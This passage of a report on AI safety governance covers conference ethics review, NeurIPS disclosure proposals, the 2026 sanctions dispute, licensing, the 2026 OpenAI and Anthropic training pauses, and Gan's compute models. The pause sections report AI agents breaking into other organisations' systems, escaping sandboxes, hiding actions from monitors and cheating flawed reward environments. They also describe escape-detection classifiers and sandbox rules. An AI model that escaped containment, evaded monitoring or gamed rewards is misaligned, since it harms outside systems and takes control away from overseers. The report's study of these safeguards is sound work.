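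The 17 percent figure does not measure the flags' effect. Some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons, and others may have abandoned projects because of a flag, which the study could not find. Leaving the research unchanged was also sometimes the right response, since many flags at NeurIPS turned out to be mistaken. The study still gives good reason to doubt that a flag alone usually changes the research.

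Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review the ethics of a project before its authors collect data. Early review could prevent harm that reviewers could otherwise only criticise after it happened. But it would suit some safety research badly, because a developer may change a model while researchers wait for permission to test it.

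Conference rules can have some influence earlier in the research process if institutions copy them, because an employer or university, unlike a conference, can stop a project before it starts. Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their own ethics reviews.

### A proposal to check safety claims

A developer might publish a paper concluding that its model gives little help to someone making a biological weapon, but withhold the test questions, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to check. It calls on NeurIPS to require evidence for any claim that a frontier model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate.

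Authors would list each such claim and the material needed to check it, and how much they could claim would depend on how much they let others see. They would also have to specify which version of the model they tested, under what conditions and with which safeguards running, and how uncertain the result was.

| Level of disclosure | When it applies | What authors provide | What they can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
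| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Test questions, code, scoring rules and model version | Whatever the evidence ordinarily supports |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but experts can review the material in confidence | Private access for reviewers, plus a public summary and reasons for the secrecy | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | A public explanation of why | Background only, and not that a model is safe to release |

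A confidential panel of five to seven people, mostly from universities and government AI safety institutes, would review the controlled material. They would work on secure systems run by an outside host, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, and could not keep copies. Having a host addresses a problem with the H5N1 papers, when no agency would take responsibility for sharing the sensitive details. The proposed hosts would still have to agree.

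In an invented example, Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a paper that tests a model with 2,400 questions about weapons of mass destruction. The panel accepts the authors' claim but publishes three caveats. Readers don't see the questions, but they learn from one caveat that the AI model that scored the answers disagreed with most human judges about 8 percent of the time.

The scheme would begin with the list of claims. In its second year, the panel would examine at most five papers, each taking 40 to 60 hours of members' time. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions, so five is a tiny share, although most submissions would make no such claim. Authors who did not justify their secrecy would first have to revise the paper. If they refused to disclose more, NeurIPS would label the claim as restricted, and it could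 reject a paper whose authors had asked for confidential review in bad faith.

Developers could avoid these rules by publishing on their own sites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it credibility, and that refusing even confidential review would itself be informative. This is a fair answer for papers that developers want reviewed, but developers make many of their most important safety claims in system cards and risk reports, which they can publish without a conference. NeurIPS could influence those documents only indirectly, for example if regulators gave more weight to claims that had passed its review.

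The rules might also be hardest on independent researchers. Someone who tests a closed model through an ordinary account cannot give a panel private access to the model's internal workings, and may not know which version she used. NeurIPS would need to excuse authors from providing what only the developer has. Otherwise it could weaken or reject an outsider's findings because the developer kept information secret.

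### The dispute over US sanctions

Professional bodies can also pass on government restrictions and may apply them more broadly than the law requires. On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook barring papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database that listed many more organisations than NeurIPS had to exclude. The rule appeared to shut out Chinese companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

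Chinese professional bodies responded within days. HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* (2026) reports that on 25 March the China Computer Federation urged scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The next day, the Chinese Association of Automation said it would remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting funding applications to attend NeurIPS and said it would not count papers from that year's conference when researchers applied for its projects. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that some senior researchers resigned from their roles at NeurIPS.

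NeurIPS reversed the rule four days after publishing it. In an apology on its website, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. It replaced the linked list with a narrower one and welcomed papers from "all compliant institutions and individuals", so some exclusions remain.

The boycott continued after the reversal, and in April CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS 2026 papers. An anonymous Chinese scientist who had helped to run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit, for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" at home. This single account doesn't show how many papers were withheld. But the potential loss was large, because China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers presented at NeurIPS the year before.

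The engineering society IEEE had a similar dispute in 2019. Synced's *NeurIPS Paper Reviews Released, Controversies Resurface* describes how IEEE barred employees of Huawei and 68 affiliates from reviewing unpublished papers, a restriction it lifted soon afterwards. Neither rule made an exception for safety research, so the NeurIPS rule would have applied to a sanctioned company's paper on preventing dangerous AI behaviour as much as to its paper on making models faster.

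### The ACM code and licensed professions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, has a code of ethics that covers its members' work as well as their publications. The current version, from 2018, requires members to avoid harm, thoroughly evaluate the risks of computer systems and report signs of danger. Under the code, they may need to blow the whistle if their managers do nothing.

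An engineer at a frontier developer could cite the ACM Code of Ethics if her manager told her to skip a safety test. But the company could replace her with someone who had never joined ACM, and a colleague who ran the project without the test would risk little more than losing his ACM membership.

| Person | Who can discipline them for professional misconduct | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|
| ACM member | ACM | Membership and access to ACM activities |
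| Doctor in the United States | A state medical board | The legal right to practise in that state |
| Licensed engineer in the United States | A state engineering board | The right to approve plans that require a licensed engineer |
| AI researcher who belongs to no society | An employer or a conference | A job or a publication, but not the right to work in AI |

ACM also has some influence through its publications. It published about 40,000 articles in 2025, according to The Wire China, so a ban from its journals could hurt an academic more than losing membership. A ban would matter much less to someone whose employer keeps their work secret.

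### Should AI researchers need a licence?

A licence could give researchers more power to refuse to approve unsafe work. If an engineer will not approve an unsafe bridge, her employer cannot give the plans to an unlicensed colleague to sign. An AI researcher with similar authority could hold up a release until the company had finished its tests. A licensing board could also hear disputes like the one between OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed. It could examine confidential evidence and decide impartially whether someone had broken a professional duty, which neither the company nor its former employees can do.

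However, a board needs agreed standards, and AI has few. Civil engineers can calculate whether a beam will hold, but AI evaluators have no equally settled way to tell whether a model is safe. A board that wrote strict rules too early might punish researchers for using better methods. It might also treat safety experiments that deliberately produce dangerous behaviour as misconduct.

Licensing could also exclude useful outsiders. Reid Southen, an artist who tested Midjourney's image generator, might not qualify, and neither might students and biologists who test chatbots. Large developers could easily pay for their staff to become licensed, and might gain influence over the licensing board because they employ so many of the experts.

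Software engineering is a discouraging precedent. The United States introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most software engineers had little reason to take the exam because they did not need the licence for their jobs. Many states also let manufacturers' employees do engineering work without a licence, and a similar exemption for AI companies would cover most of the people who build frontier models.

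A narrower rule would require a licence only for the person who certifies that a frontier model is safe enough to release. Students and independent testers could work as they do now, and the person signing would risk their career by approving a model without adequate evidence. This is more promising than licensing all AI researchers, but it would still require a standard for adequate evidence. It would also need a law, because neither ACM nor NeurIPS can stop a company from releasing a model without a licensed person's signature.

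## Pauses in AI training and their effect on safety research

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and testing of their newest models because AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of these pauses lasted days or weeks, and the companies used the time mainly to improve their security. The pauses also stopped some safety research, including tests by outside evaluators. Some researchers and executives want a longer, more general slowdown so that safety research can catch up. How much that would help depends on how productive the research is and whether researchers could still use the newest models.

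### What the companies paused

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives another reason for slowing down, which was early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

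Anthropic found in July that its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the pauses that followed. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped work on its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

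| Developer | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet | From July, with work resuming case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators' hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
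| Anthropic | Its own hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |

The companies made these decisions themselves, but under outside pressure. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Many employees of both companies had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter calling for an international slowdown.

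Investors and competitors press AI developers not to pause training. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments can afford a two-week pause much more easily than a two-year one.

### The safety research that stopped

When Anthropic paused outside hacking tests, it interrupted work that it could not fully replace. Anthropic writes that its partners provide independent assessments and more varied test environments than it could build alone. The partners were also testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards, which researchers with ordinary accounts cannot use.

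Anthropic had a good reason to stop, because the tests had caused the harm. In the incidents it disclosed in July, a testing partner's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, though the models had been told it was not. More tests in the same environment could have led to more break-ins.

When the tests resumed, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new practices. Evaluators should normally run hacking tests in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without internet access. Before testing begins, they should confirm that each challenge is solvable and have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision. During the test, they should monitor the model continuously and stop it if it goes beyond its instructions.

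These precautions are sensible, but they take time that evaluators often lack. An evaluator who has five days with a model and spends two checking the sandbox has only three left for the test. Anthropic could offset this by giving evaluators the model earlier.

On 18 August, many of OpenAI's Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work to those systems first, so safety researchers probably waited less than their colleagues. They also needed more computing, because the company's new monitoring added, by its own estimate, about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In September, OpenAI halted evaluation as well as training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

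Neither company says how many safety studies it delayed. The delays were probably small compared with those in biology, where the gain-of-function pause delayed some projects by more than three years.

### What the companies did with the time

Anthropic built an AI classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. The company also searched transcripts of recent internal tests and found several badly configured sandboxes that models had exploited, but no case in which this had compromised an outside system.

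During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, reached the internet and found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

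Most of this was security engineering. An earlier pause at Anthropic is more relevant to alignment. In reinforcement learning, models attempt tasks in "environments", and a model can earn its reward by cheating if an environment is badly designed. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

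Anthropic later tested the effect of such flaws by training a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment is good evidence that bad environments can make a model dangerous, but it does not show how much the April freeze helped, because Anthropic deliberately concentrated the flaws in this model's training.

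The freeze did not prevent the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about environments as false alarms. It also acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

A pause can free staff as well as time, but those staff may not move into safety research. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security. The company prioritized this effort over other work, including research where necessary.

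### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing the whole industry. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

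Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one. He compares studying alignment in the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers used it to advance alignment.

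According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei would use the time gained by pacing development to run AI companies more carefully, improve alignment, study the inner workings of models and test them for longer. He does not want to halt training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

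The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks a year or two is far too little time. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

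Neither side has measured how much a year of research improves safety. Amodei is optimistic because he thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, while Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

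### Do safety researchers need newer models?

Researchers can still study existing models during a pause in training. A team studying how a model represents its goals could spend a year on one model instead of starting again with each release. The team's results would also be easier to repeat.

But some dangers may appear only in more capable models. Amodei's comparison with bacteria can be used against his own argument. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about those of 2026, today's models may be a poor guide to those of 2029. Supporters of a pause can reply that researchers have not yet solved the cheating and deception they can already see. That is a good reason to slow down now, but it becomes weaker if a pause lasts long enough for researchers to learn all they can from existing models.

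AI models also do some of the safety work. OpenAI's agents found the flaws in its research systems, and Anthropic uses AI to review its training environments. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. If each new generation is much better at such work, a pause in training also delays help with safety.

This evidence is strongest for security, where success is easy to check because an agent either escapes the sandbox or does not. An AI's claim that another AI has good intentions is much harder to check. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous", and does not expect those plans to reduce the time needed for alignment to a year or two.

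The effect of a pause on safety research therefore depends on whether the pause covers training new models or using existing ones. If OpenAI had stopped all use of its agents in September, it could not have used them to find those flaws.

### Where more safety computing should come from

Safety research competes with other work for computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a single company divides its computing between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. He asks whether extra computing for safety should be taken from serving customers or from capability research.

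In the model, capability rises from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when it beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. This takes 18 months at full speed, with half the computing power going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The company's total computing power doubles every six months.

Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous. At any moment, the chance of a catastrophe per month is

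[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S),

where F is capability and the pace is how fast it is rising. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability, and k(F) is the danger of moving on to a stronger one. Slower progress means more months of exposure to the first danger, but it also gives researchers more time to build up S before stronger models arrive.

Knowledge gained each month is 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)], where s is the share of computing that goes to safety. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing, because researchers also learn from models already in use. The rest has diminishing returns to computing, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent raises total learning by only about a fifth.

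Suppose the company moves 25 percentage points of its computing into safety. The results below follow from Gan's formulas.

| | Full speed | Customers give up 25 points | Capability research gives up 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Safety research | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Customers | 45% | 20% | 45% |
| Months to finish | 18 | 18 | 22.1 |
| Safety knowledge (S) at the end | 1.55 | 2.67 | 3.28 |
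| Final danger, as a share of what it would be without safety knowledge | 21% | 7% | 4% |

If the burden falls on customers, they lose a third of the value of their AI services over the 18 months. If it falls on capability research, customers keep their share but wait four months longer for the best model, and safety researchers get four more months. The total risk does not fall as sharply as the figures in the last row, because a slower company spends longer at each dangerous level.

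Gan finds that the better source of computing for extra safety research depends on how much computing customers can use once capability research is finished. If they can use more than 63.5 percent of the total, delaying that point deprives them of a lot of service, so the computing should come from their share alone. Otherwise, some should also come from capability research. These results assume that the company limits customers' total losses to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Within that limit, extra safety research that uses customers' computing and is concentrated early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent.

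Different assumptions would reverse the choice. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of computing, cutting it causes little delay, so it should give up as much computing as customers can use. This may be true of Anthropic, whose accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research may be below 64 percent.

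The productivity of safety research matters even more for the argument about pauses. If it is below about 16 percent of what Gan assumes, slowing capability research by itself makes a catastrophe more likely, because the extra months of danger outweigh the extra knowledge. Gan sets his assumed productivity so that a twelve-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, a figure he takes from a judgment by the AI Futures Project. The model helps show what would follow if that judgment were right, but because it assumes the judgment, it cannot be evidence that a pause would work.

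Gan also finds that a company should usually do more of its safety research early, when computing is less valuable to customers and the knowledge can protect more of the later models. This could change if advances in AI made safety researchers more than about three times as productive. An AI that could do most alignment research well might raise productivity that much, which would be a reason to save some of the computing for later.

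### Limiting both risk and delay

A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), examines whether a regulator could promise both to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. The limit on delay represents the lead over a rival.

Without safety research, the final model in this example would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months with all the company's computing devoted to safety. The regulator allows 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

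The company could keep both by doing only safety research at first, then following its original development schedule after the delay. Because its computing quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing for the capability research that would previously have taken half. At the productivity Gan assumes, the version of this plan that takes the least value from customers begins with 7.5 months of safety research and reduces the value of their services over five years by 4.1 percent. But the plan depends on the company continuing to buy computing at the same rate during the pause, and investors might not pay for that.

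The two papers address different uncertainties. A rule that sets shares of computing lets a company predict its delay but leaves the risk to the public unknown. A cap on risk limits what the public is exposed to, but the company can't predict its delay, and enforcing the cap requires a way to measure the risk, which nobody has yet.

### Bans on research and exemptions for safety

Some proposals would restrict AI research as well as training or release. Gan compares several, and they would affect safety researchers very differently.

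| Rule | Effect on safety research | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause with all computing serving customers | No computing for it | That nobody is training or improving models |
| Pause with an exemption for safety | Gets the computing that capability research gives up | That the "safety" computing really goes to safety |
| Minimum share for safety research | At least a fixed share, such as 25 percent | How the company classifies its work |
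| Older models for capability research | No direct limit | Which model the capability researchers use |
| Monthly cap on risk | Gets more computing when the company reaches the cap | The risk itself |

A draft international agreement that MIRI researchers published in 2025 would go further than a pause at one company. It would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to enforce. Research into training powerful models on fewer chips could have both effects.

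Any such ban needs a way to separate dangerous research from safety research, which is difficult because the same work can be both. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer and also more useful for building the next model. Companies can relabel capability research as safety if the exemption for safety research is too broad, but a narrow exemption could stop research that would make the ban unnecessary.

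Gan's first paper suggests that this classification deserves a lot of attention. He considers a regulator who must set the shares of computing without knowing how safety research works. In his tests, being wrong about how productive the research is does little harm. Not knowing whether safety research also advances capability does much more harm, because that changes how much safety research the regulator can allow.

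During a pause in AI training, companies should not decide alone what counts as safety research, since they gain from a broad definition. Embedded evaluators could check how a company uses its computing power, but they would need technical expertise and the authority to challenge what the company labels as safety research. A government agency would have more authority but would probably know less about the research.

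One compromise would let researchers study existing models freely and require review only for projects that train new ones. This would protect most research on how models work internally. But Anthropic's experiment with the 80 flawed environments would need a review, since it involved training a model to misbehave. Reviewers would have to decide quickly, or the pause would delay the kind of research it is supposed to make time for.
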